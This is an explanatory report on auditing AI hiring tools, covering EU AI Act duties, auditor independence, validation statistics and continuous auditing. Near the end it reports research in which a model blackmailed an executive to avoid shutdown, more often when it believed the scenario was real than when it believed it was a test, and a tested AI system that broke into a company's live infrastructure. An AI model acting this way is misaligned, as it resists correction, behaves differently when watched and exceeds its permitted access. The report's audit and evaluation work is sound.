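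TS 6254 also uses the term behavioural accuracy for how well an explanation's implied outcomes match the system's actual decisions. A false explanation can score perfectly on this measure, as "The model selects people with five years' experience" does by correctly predicting every decision that Model B made in the audit data. TS 6254 has a clause on evaluating explanations, but the whole document is only guidance.

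The AI Act gives rejected applicants their own right to an explanation. The consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most listed high-risk systems, including hiring tools. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

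An employer might tell a rejected applicant that its AI tool recommended rejection because the applicant had too little experience, and that a recruiter agreed. Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the employer to show that the lack of experience lowered the applicant's score, or that the recommendation influenced the recruiter.

The date this right takes effect is also debatable. Under *Article 113*, as amended, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the postponed sections. But the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk are postponed until 2 December 2027. If an applicant relies on Article 86 before then, the employer will probably argue that it does not yet apply to hiring tools.

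The Court of Justice of the European Union came closer to requiring faithfulness in its 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case concerned a customer who wanted a phone contract and was rated financially unreliable by an automated assessment. The Court held that, under EU data protection law, the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The information must concern the individual case and include the possible effects of different data, so it resembles a counterfactual explanation.

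The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation invented afterwards. However, the ruling doesn't prescribe a test for distinguishing an invented explanation from a true one, and the customer can't run one alone. The ruling's treatment of trade secrets may help. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that a company claiming secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority with the necessary skills could then compare the explanation with the model.

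The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the ruling should guide how employers and other deployers apply Article 86. It wants EU guidelines under which explanations let people recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it. This reading is reasonable because Article 86 and the right the Court interpreted have similar purposes. But Article 86 lacks the words "actually applied", and it only covers cases where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Article 86 may therefore matter most where a recruiter truly makes the decision, since the right the Court interpreted concerns automated decisions.

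None of these documents requires a provider or an employer to produce causal evidence or to test whether an explanation is faithful. An employer can put such a test in its contract with the provider. For example, the contract could require the provider to take 500 rejections, change the factor listed as decisive in the tool's explanation of each, and show that the recommendation changes in at least 90% of them. An auditor could repeat that test and fail the provider if fewer than 90% change.

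### When outcomes are enough

There is a good case for auditing outcomes rather than explanations. Doctors prescribe some medicines because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. An applicant who wrongly loses an interview is no better off if the model's decision has an intelligible explanation. Language models' explanations also often omit what influenced their outputs, so the outputs are usually better evidence.

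An auditor can also learn what influences a model from its outputs alone, for example by adding a career gap to an application and checking whether the output changes. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varies names instead, adapting a well-known field experiment in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names. The paper warns that one type of question isn't enough to measure a model's biases.

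*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés, with instructions to disregard the candidate's name and gender. All five still favoured women. An auditor who read only the instructions and the models' stated reasons might have passed them, but comparing the outputs would have revealed the bias.

An auditor can therefore use outcomes alone to determine how often the tool is wrong, whether its errors fall more heavily on one group, and whether a repair reduced them. The auditor can do this for Models A and B without knowing which is which.

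The auditor needs to know the cause when someone has to choose a repair, when an applicant claims that the tool cost them an interview, or when the employer wants to use the tool on different people. Suppose the employer in the two-model example starts advertising more widely, and 200 experienced people from the south apply. Model A would recommend interviews for all of them and Model B for none. An audit of outcomes would reveal this difference only after Model B had rejected 200 people, but the auditor could have found it beforehand with one invented application.

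## Accountability and who may audit

An auditor may find out exactly why a hiring tool rejected good applicants and still not know who should be held accountable. Several companies usually build and run such a tool, and each can do roughly what it promised even though the tool fails.

### One failure, five explanations

Suppose the provider's tool sends each CV to another company's general-purpose language model, which extracts the dates. The tool then scores those dates. A consultancy, the integrator, wrote the software that connects the model, the tool and the employer's recruitment system.

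On 3 March the developer releases a new version of the model. For a job the applicant still holds, the old version gave the current date as the end date, but the new version leaves it blank. The integrator's software counts a job without an end date as zero months, so over the next four weeks the tool recommends rejecting 140 suitable applicants. Recruiters confirm 120 of these rejections.

| Company | What it did | Whom it can blame | Record that would help settle the matter |
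|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Changed how the model reports dates | The provider, for ignoring the release notes | The release notes and their date |
| Provider | Scored the dates it received correctly | The developer for the change, the integrator for the zero | The model version behind each result |
| Integrator | Followed the provider's specification | The provider, because the specification didn't mention blanks | The specification it received |
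| Employer | Followed the instructions for use | The provider, because the screen showed too little experience | A copy of what recruiters saw |
| Auditor | Tested the scoring model in January and passed it | The employer, for ordering an audit of the scoring model alone | The contract for the audit |

All five explanations can be true. Sending a single CV through the whole chain on 4 March could have exposed the fault, but no contract made anyone responsible for doing so.

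An authority would probably start with the provider, because the AI Act gives providers most of the duties for high-risk systems. Article 25, as adopted in 2024, also requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. An integrator that substantially modifies a high-risk system can legally become its provider, although Davis and colleagues cite legal research that finds the threshold ambiguous.

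A small company may struggle to get useful terms from a much larger supplier. Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Its only recourse was a Google Form. The employer in the example has more bargaining power with its provider, and could require it to test the whole chain whenever anyone changes a component.

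### Audits without a clear auditor

In their review, Davis and colleagues looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, the kind that could have caught the blank dates. They searched six databases for papers that mention auditing near terms such as "machine learning". Two reviewers voted on each paper, agreeing on 82% of the first 50, and discussed disagreements with a third. All the reviewers then coded a third of the 58 selected documents, and the lead reviewer coded the full set, so the percentages depend heavily on one person's reading.

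Only 26 of the 58 documents use the word "auditor", and most of those don't specify the auditor's position or qualifications. Developers of the audited system take part in the audit in 27 documents. Users lead it in 23, usually by reporting faults they run into. On average, three roles share the auditing in each document, and it is often unclear who leads or who is responsible for the result. Nearly three quarters of the audits are internal. At most two documents (fewer than 5%) refer to an established standard or certification.

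Sharing the work can improve an audit. In one audit of a radiology system, a radiologist and a data scientist had to sit together and review every case where the AI had failed, and neither could have done this as well alone. But someone still has to take responsibility for the findings. If the provider's developers choose the test cases, run the tests and judge the results, they are auditing themselves, even if an outsider attends the meetings.

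Most of the documents are proposals, so these figures don't show how often companies leave the auditor's role unclear in practice. In one of the real audits, of the hiring platform Pymetrics, the outside auditors cooperated with the company to get access, but examined only one product because they couldn't get access to others. An audit with that scope could easily miss a fault in the software between two companies' products. Davis and colleagues found that providers and integrators rarely worked together to trace a fault along the whole supply chain.

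### Which systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, the provider needs a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated for this work. Article 43, as adopted in 2024, divides them as follows:

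| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring tools and most other listed uses, such as education and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face identification | The provider or a notified body if the provider fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The same rule, but a public authority takes the place of the notified body |
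| Products that already fall under listed EU safety laws, such as many medical devices | Whoever those laws specify, often a notified body |

If EN 18286 on quality management is still the only harmonised standard when the duties apply, providers of face identification systems will have to use an outside assessor. The hiring tool's provider can assess itself, even though it has just as few standards to follow. Once the other standards are ready, the face identification providers may be able to assess themselves too.

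There are good reasons for self-assessment. The provider already has the code, the data and people who understand them, and a small company avoids fees and a possible wait. According to the Act's recital 125, legislators also considered how much experience existing certifiers had and how these risks differ from those of ordinary products. They limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" and gave the Commission the power to extend it later to uses such as hiring. A provider that assesses its own tool is still responsible for it. It has to sign a declaration that the tool conforms, which authorities can later check.

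Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) argue for mandatory independent audits in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper for the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute. They say that self-certification contradicts basic principles of independent oversight, particularly in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. They also want repeated audits and a role for the people the systems affect. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could earn money from such audits, but the argument is strong without their endorsement. Applicants can't choose which tool scores them and rarely learn when it is wrong, so the provider faces little pressure from the people it harms.

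An outside auditor would still depend on the available criteria. An outsider who applies the provider's own error limit to the provider's test will also pass the tool. The outsider adds more by choosing different test cases or asking why the provider chose that limit. A law that requires outside audits but lets the provider set the test would achieve much less than Berendt and colleagues want. Until legislators or standards bodies settle this, an employer can ask in its contract for an outside audit in which the auditor chooses the test cases.

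### Standards for auditors

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the main international standard for AI auditors. It sets requirements for companies that audit and certify AI management systems, and builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems.

The general standard allows certification companies to earn their income from the clients they certify, though it describes this as a threat to their impartiality. The companies must identify and manage such threats, and may not sell advice on management systems. A company that has carried out a client's internal audits must wait at least two years before certifying the same system.

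These rules would keep the hiring tool's provider from buying advice and a certificate from the same company. But they concern management systems, so a certification company could follow every rule without employing anyone who knows how to test whether recruiters notice a wrong recommendation.

EN 18274, on the competence of AI ethicists, could help an employer choose someone to question the provider's fairness measure. But competence does not guarantee independence, because a well-qualified ethicist may work for the provider whose tool is under review.

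Two further documents cover assessing AI systems more generally. Portail Qualité listed both as under development in July 2026. The European draft, prEN 18285, is a framework for conformity assessment. The international one, ISO/IEC 42007, will offer guidance to people who develop assessment schemes, so someone will still have to write a scheme for hiring tools after it is published.

Notified bodies have stricter rules in the Act itself. Article 31, as adopted in 2024, requires them to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and bars them from giving advice that could compromise their judgement. None of this applies to an auditor whom the employer hires voluntarily. The employer and the auditor would have to settle at least these points by contract:

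- which qualifications the team needs to test recruiters as well as software;
- how much of the auditor's income may come from one client;
- whether the auditor may choose the sample and widen the scope after finding a problem;
- who sees the report, and whether the client can withhold it.

An employer that controls which audit reports are published can take advantage of chance. In the earlier example, an employer that should fail the check on opened applications still has a 29% chance of passing when the auditor samples 100 files. If the employer hires three auditors and each draws a separate sample, the chance that at least one passes it rises to about 64%. The employer could then publish a passing report and withhold the others, even though all three auditors worked honestly. Preventing this would require the employer to disclose every audit it ordered, including those it stopped early.

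### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models have a similar problem, for which there are more detailed proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company. At the fourth level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

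The proposal recommends the first level, which it considers the peak of current practice, as a baseline for all advanced AI. It recommends the second level, in which auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements, as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

Such levels would make it harder to advertise a shallow audit as a deep one. A buyer of the hiring tool would also benefit from knowing whether the auditor ran the tests or only read the provider's account of them. A level doesn't indicate whether the system is safe, though. A thorough audit can find serious problems, so buyers learn very little from a company that advertises "audited at level two" without giving the result.

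*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors protect their independence by disclosing their financial relationships and waiting before they move between audit work and industry jobs. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

It proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to enforce standards like these, modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The government would give final approval to the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would help because a written standard alone can't check whether auditors follow it. Without good technical criteria, though, the body could establish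 that an auditor was independent and careful, but not that the auditor had measured the right thing.

The proposal has many authors, some of whom work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that evaluate AI models. These organisations could gain from greater demand for audits, although they would also have to meet the stricter rules.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with evaluators

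Some of these organisations have since gained much deeper access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

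Giving up a veto is a real concession, since a company that can block reports can ensure that only favorable ones are published. The other terms still matter, including when a report is published. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a report comes out three months late, the company may already have replaced the model it describes.

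Anthropic compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The bank comparison suggests it may not, because a bank examiner works for a public authority that can order changes, whereas METR can only report what it finds. Its reports could embarrass Anthropic into acting, but the company decides what to do.

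### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it asks of companies that train and deploy advanced models:

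1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the internal and external auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

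This structure is sensible, and the fourth layer lets the auditor report to someone other than the managers who run the controls. But the accord creates no new legal requirements and only mentions possible laws or regulations later. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start".

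Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against, and those standards will be its own. None of the deadlines is for completing an audit.

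Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls and limit the audit to the parts that work best. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the criticism is still fair because the third layer could cover anything from a week of interviews to a year of testing.

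Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent checks on the quality of audits, and reports in which assessors state what they left out. Stating omissions would be cheap and useful for the hiring tool as well. If the auditor had stated in the January report that they tested only the scoring model, the employer would have known that nobody had checked the dates. Desai also warns that smaller developers must be able to afford an assessment. A requirement that only the largest companies can meet could leave much of the market unaudited.

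### Who writes the standards

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the organisations under audit will help decide what auditors look for. This resembles the complaint that companies dominate the European committee, JTC 21. Berendt and colleagues add that civil society groups and academics often have only observer status. Under the AI Act, participants must seek a balanced representation of interests, but a standard can be valid without achieving it.

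In its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to make the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes public, require consultants to name the clients they represent, and improve the balance of interests. The group relied partly on a 2016 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. It argued that the rule of law therefore requires openness about how the standards are written.

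The European Commission replied that it accepts a duty to monitor the work closely. Seven of its officials are registered observers on the committee, where they advise on the law but have no vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed and commented on all the draft standards. The Commission still regards standardisation as a private activity. It says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the correct procedure and fits the law.

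That defence is weakest on the experts' affiliations. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for them in 2025, the Commission said it had no documents showing who employed the experts. It also said it did not receive one working group's agendas and minutes directly, although its officials attend working group meetings. It is hard to see how the Commission can monitor the balance of interests closely without knowing whom the experts work for. The Ombudsman's decision to ask for more openness without finding maladministration seems fair, because the Commission had followed the existing rules and those rules leave outsiders with little to check.

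The European Parliament and the member states can object to a harmonised standard, but neither can veto one, as Berendt and colleagues write. After an objection, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard.

Even finished standards are hard for outsiders to use, because standards bodies sell them. Portail Qualité, for example, directs readers of its list to an online shop. A large certification company can easily afford them, but a rejected applicant, or a small charity that wants to check an auditor's work, may have to pay to learn what the criteria were. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org and another non-profit, that the public interest required the Commission to disclose four harmonised standards, three of them about toys. The ruling covered finished texts and did not decide whether the public may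 see a committee's minutes, which could reveal who argued for a looser requirement.

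## Validating a system before and during deployment

An independent auditor who is free to publish still needs a way to decide whether the hiring tool is fit for its job. Kuch and Kirmes argue in *AI Certification* that the procedures for certifying AI products are largely in place, but the testing tools and metrics are still under development. Both work for Germany's national accreditation body, so they know the procedures well. An auditor can therefore look up how to run a certification but may find no agreed metrics to use in it.

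An agreed validation framework would set the measures, test methods, thresholds and retesting rules for deciding whether a system is fit for its use.

### The parts of a validation framework

| Part | Example for the hiring tool | What standards provide |
|---|---|---|
| The property claimed | The tool seldom rejects suitable applicants at this employer | A duty to describe the intended use |
| A measure, with evidence that it tracks the property | The share of applicants a panel found suitable whom the tool rejects, with a check of the panel against later job performance | Many measures, but little on whether they track anything |
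| Representative test cases | Recent applications to this employer, including unusual ones | A general duty, and measures of data quality |
| A threshold, with a reason | At most 20%, because recruiters alone reject 25% | Duties to set and justify one, but no values |
| An estimate of uncertainty | 19% measured, with a range of 17.3% to 20.7% | A duty to document it, in one specification |
| Events that require retesting | A new model version, a new kind of job | Some general triggers |

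Validation starts with a claim about the system, because the other parts of validation depend on that claim. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, recommended that audits at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations. An auditor can't validate "our tool is accurate" because the claim doesn't specify the task or the kind of error.

Standards are strongest on how to calculate a measure. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TR 42106* page describes a planned standard, ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring the performance of models that classify or recommend, which would suit the hiring tool. StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282 AI* describes another draft, which covers systems that process language and includes guidance on choosing and interpreting evaluation methods. The public could comment on its German and English versions until 4 November 2026.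 With such standards, two auditors should get the same number from the same data, but somebody still has to show that the applicants the panel considers suitable are the ones who do the job well.

The uncertainty row gives the 95% confidence interval for a test on 2,000 suitable applicants. The interval extends past the provider's limit of 20%, so the test hasn't quite shown that the tool meets that limit.

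### The drafts on accuracy and robustness

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked for standards on accuracy and robustness by 31 August 2025. "Where applicable", they must include validation and testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". In late 2025, Portail Qualité still listed both subjects together as part 2 of prEN 18229. They are now parts 4 and 5. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both projects, nearly a year after the Commission's deadline, and lists no draft of either.

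CEN-CENELEC had hoped to make the AI Act standards available by the end of 2026. If the accuracy part reaches a public draft as fast as the oversight part did, and then moves as fast as EN 18286, it will be harmonised around the end of 2027, when the duties for hiring tools begin. It probably won't contain a threshold for hiring tools, because StandICT.eu describes it as not specific to any sector.

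ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical tests of robustness. It requires developers to describe the conditions the system should withstand, collect representative data, and test each disturbance separately where possible and then in meaningful combinations. For the hiring tool, testers might add typing errors to applications, then change the date format, then do both.

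The draft also requires a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the context and good practice, but it gives no values. A developer that sets no threshold at the start must define one during design "considering a baseline performance evaluation". That wording lets a developer measure its model's performance before choosing the threshold, so the date of the threshold matters here too.

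### How many tests are enough

Suppose the provider claims that its tool misreads the dates on fewer than 1% of CVs, and an auditor checks 300 CVs without finding an error. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is

*(1 − p)ⁿ.*

The auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05*, which is about −3. For small *p*, *ln(1 − p)* is very close to *−p*, so

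*p ≈ 3 / n.*

With 300 tests, the result is 1%. A tool that failed more often than that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can claim a rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests. The numbers rise if the auditor finds failures:

| Failures found | Tests needed to support a rate below 1% | Tests needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
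|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The auditor has to choose a row before testing starts, because continuing to test until the results fit one of the rows gives less than 95% confidence.

Good tools are also more likely to fail small tests. A tool that misreads 0.5% of CVs, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure. If the auditor runs 775 tests and allows three failures, its chance of passing rises to 46%. A provider that is confident in its tool should therefore prefer the larger test.

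After a failure, the provider will probably repair the tool and run the same 300 CVs again. A clean result then shows only that the repair worked on those CVs. To support the 1% claim, the auditor needs to test the tool on 300 new CVs.

### When live cases differ from the tests

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble live use. Suppose the auditor made the 300 test CVs by saving 30 real ones in ten layouts each. If the tool reads either all ten versions of a CV correctly or all ten incorrectly, the auditor has in effect run only 30 tests, and finding no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

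Unrepresentative tests are worse, because running more of them doesn't help. Suppose 4% of real applicants upload a photograph of their CV, but all the test CVs are typed files. If the tool misreads half the photographs, it fails on at least 2% of live applications, twice the rate the test seemed to rule out. Write *s* for the share of live cases of a kind that nobody tested. The live failure rate is then

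*(1 − s) × (rate on tested kinds) + s × (rate on untested kinds).*

If testing puts an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate for typed CVs but provides no information about photographs, the live failure rate could be as high as 5%. Testing another 3,000 typed CVs would reduce that figure only to about 4%, while testing a few dozen photographs would probably reveal the problem. An auditor should therefore compare the test cases with a month of live applications before calculating any confidence level.

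### Why a result from before release expires

Even a representative test becomes outdated. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 14% of suitable applicants with unbroken careers and 64% of those with a career gap. If one applicant in ten has a gap, the overall rate is 19%, within the provider's limit. If a large factory nearby then closes and the share with a gap rises to three in ten, the tool wrongly rejects 29% of suitable applicants, although nobody has changed it. This is data drift, meaning live inputs no longer resemble those in the training or test data. ISO/IEC gives a similar example of a speech system tested on equal numbers of men and women and then used where 80% of speakers are men.

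Updates are the more familiar cause of a result becoming invalid, as with the language model that began to leave end dates blank. Some are easy to overlook, such as moving a neural network to different hardware, which ISO/IEC warns can change its numerical accuracy and so affect its robustness. New users can invalidate a result too, for example when a second employer sets a different cut-off or its recruiters trust the scores more.

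Of all the changes made to a system, new tools can have the largest effect. If the hiring tool gains the ability to search the web or email applicants, earlier tests of its scores provide no evidence about what it will search for or write. Tools can also make testing dangerous. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes how a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a test of its hacking skills and got into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

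Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing centre, compares the testing of advanced AI to checking a computer chip only at the end of the production line, which can show that the chip failed but not at which step. Chipmakers measure at every step. Taylor also wants US agencies to buy systems that come with evidence of what was checked, by what method and with what uncertainty. Taylor now runs a company that sells AI with "trusted outcomes" and may gain from such a rule, but an employer could sensibly ask a hiring tool's provider for the same evidence.

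### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also called TS 104 008, is the most detailed published specification for repeated testing. ETSI is the third European standards body, alongside CEN and CENELEC. Its method has six steps:

1. **Scoping (A0).** The organisation collects the requirements that apply to the system in one document. Where they conflict, law comes before harmonised standards, and those come before industry practice and internal policy.
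2. **Operationalisation (A1).** It sorts the requirements into dimensions such as accuracy and unwanted bias, identifies the risks in each, and derives measurable requirements. Each needs a metric, a measuring method and a testing frequency, and any threshold needs a justification based on the system's use.
3. **Gathering evidence (A2).** Software takes measurements from logs, data samples and the model.
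4. **Analysis (A3).** Software compares the measurements with the thresholds.
5. **Reporting (A4).** A report maps each result to a requirement and updates the system's conformity status, which the organisation must revoke or adjust if results miss their thresholds.
6. **Follow-up (A5).** The organisation corrects the fault, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

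Interested parties approve the method once, then again after significant changes. Steps A2 to A5 repeat on a schedule, whenever the organisation deploys a new model, and after events such as drift or a drop in performance.

In one of ETSI's invented examples, a customer support assistant must not leak personal data. Software scans the assistant's outputs and logs weekly and after each deployment. The limit on leaks is 0.5%, which the engineers chose partly because the scanner raises false alarms, and a measured 0.3% is rated "conformant". ETSI requires organisations to identify sources of uncertainty, but this sample report gives no range for the 0.3%. If that figure came from three leaks in 1,000 outputs, the true rate could be almost 0.8%. The scanner may also miss some leaks.

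The other example measures drift with the population stability index. Write *qᵢ* for the share of the training data in category *i*, and *pᵢ* for its share of live data. The index is

*Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).*

In ETSI's hypothetical example, a forecasting system has an index limit of 0.20. Its index reaches 0.27, so it loses its conformity status until the provider retrains it. In the hiring example, the share of applicants with career gaps rises from 10% to 30%, which also gives an index of 0.27. A daily check would have alerted the employer without anyone having to judge who was suitable. But the index measures only changes in the inputs, so it would stay at zero if the job changed and the tool kept selecting for the old skills.

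TS 104 008 covers more of the six parts than any of the drafts, and anyone who claims to follow it must meet its requirements. Its main weakness is that the organisation under audit defines the scope and leads the choice of metrics. An outside auditor verifies or accepts these choices only "where applicable". TS 104 008 is also not a harmonised standard.

For systems built from several companies' products, ETSI lets each supplier attest to its own component and pass the result along automatically. This would help an auditor find out which version of a supplier's model was running. It might not have caught the blank end dates, though, because each component could have passed its own tests.

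### What the AI Act's requirements miss for generative systems

Paul and Nandy went through Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and asked whether engineers could implement each requirement, as written, for a system built on a language model. They found seven gaps:

| Requirement | The difficulty with a generative system |
|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | The same question can produce different answers, partly because the system may look up different documents each time |
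| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A company depends on its supplier's summary of the training data, while its own document collection may change daily |
| Continuous risk management (Article 9) | A new prompt or document can change behaviour without counting as a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | An agent can act before anyone can intervene |
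| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | The possible answers are unlimited, and the Act gives no number for "appropriate levels" |
| Foreseeable risks (Article 9) | Some abilities may emerge only after training or wide use |
| Examination for bias (Article 10) | Bias may lie in tone or framing, with no yes-or-no decision to count |

The third gap has the best evidence. One company rebuilt its advice chatbot's document collection three times in six weeks without reassessing the system. The share of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, an increase too large to be due to chance. Paul and Nandy's software compares the current collection with the last version assessed and requires a new test if they differ.

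For the missing number in Article 15, they propose that the provider declare a threshold and record where it came from:

*threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop).*

If a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks and allows for a drop of three percentage points, the chatbot has to reach 92%. If the provider claims only 91%, the same drop would give 88%, so a floor of 90% applies instead. A lower claim therefore makes the test easier unless the floor is high, and the floor has to come from a published benchmark or from a harmonised standard that doesn't exist yet. The formula is an improvement because it makes the provider's choice visible, but somebody still has to judge that choice.

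The software found the same eight problems in the chatbot as a manual audit, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. This is encouraging, but the researchers tried it on only two systems, and the comparison would not reveal a problem that both methods missed. They also warn that a pass shows only that a system meets the criteria somebody encoded.

One of these findings shows why auditors should do the sampling arithmetic themselves. The company reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, and the software flagged this 0.4% sample as far too small to detect a 5% deviation in quality. The percentage is a poor guide because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on how many answers it contains. If 5% of answers were bad, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, so 50 is nearly enough for that purpose. Estimating the share of bad answers to within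 five percentage points could take about 385.

### Evidence on the validity of AI evaluations

A system can pass a test that doesn't measure what the test's name suggests. Paul and Nandy examined a second system, which wrote marketing texts. Its safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful outputs, but it let through 34% of 150 test claims that were technically true but deceptive. Saying that the filter "blocks 99.2% of harmful content" would therefore be false, even though the measurement was correct.

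Such problems are common in published benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Without such methods, a reader can't tell whether a lead of two percentage points is due to chance.

Small changes to a test can also change the results substantially. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues added one irrelevant statement to school mathematics problems, and some models' scores fell by up to 65%. Current models are far better at mathematics, but the result still matters to auditors because the original scores had suggested a reasoning ability that the models didn't reliably have. Karvonen and Marks found the same weakness in hiring tests, where adding realistic details about a company brought back a bias that simpler tests had missed.

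Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else may explain part of the difference. Even so, the difference is large enough that an auditor shouldn't assume a model will behave in use as it did in an obvious test.

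As with recruiters, the remedy is to hide realistic fictional applications among live ones. Obvious placeholders, such as the name "Test Person" or the address "1 Example Street", are a poor choice. The auditor can then check whether the tool treats the fictional applications like real ones with similar content.

### What bank models have that AI systems lack

Banks use models to estimate how much they could lose from trading, and regulators use these estimates to decide how much capital a bank must hold. Since 1996, rules from the Basel Committee, an international group of banking regulators, have required these banks to compare the estimates with actual results. Each estimate is a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Over about 250 trading days, a bank with a sound model should therefore have two or three larger losses. Up to four carry no penalty, five to nine normally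 increase the capital the bank must hold, and ten or more lead regulators to presume that the model is faulty.

These rules contain all six parts of a validation framework, and anyone can calculate their error rates. A sound model will have five or more days when losses exceed the forecast about 11% of the time. A model whose losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should will avoid a penalty about 44% of the time. Regulators knew these error rates when they chose the thresholds. The rules can't prevent the first failure. In the 2008 financial crisis, many banks' models had far more bad days than they should have, and the test detected this only after the losses.

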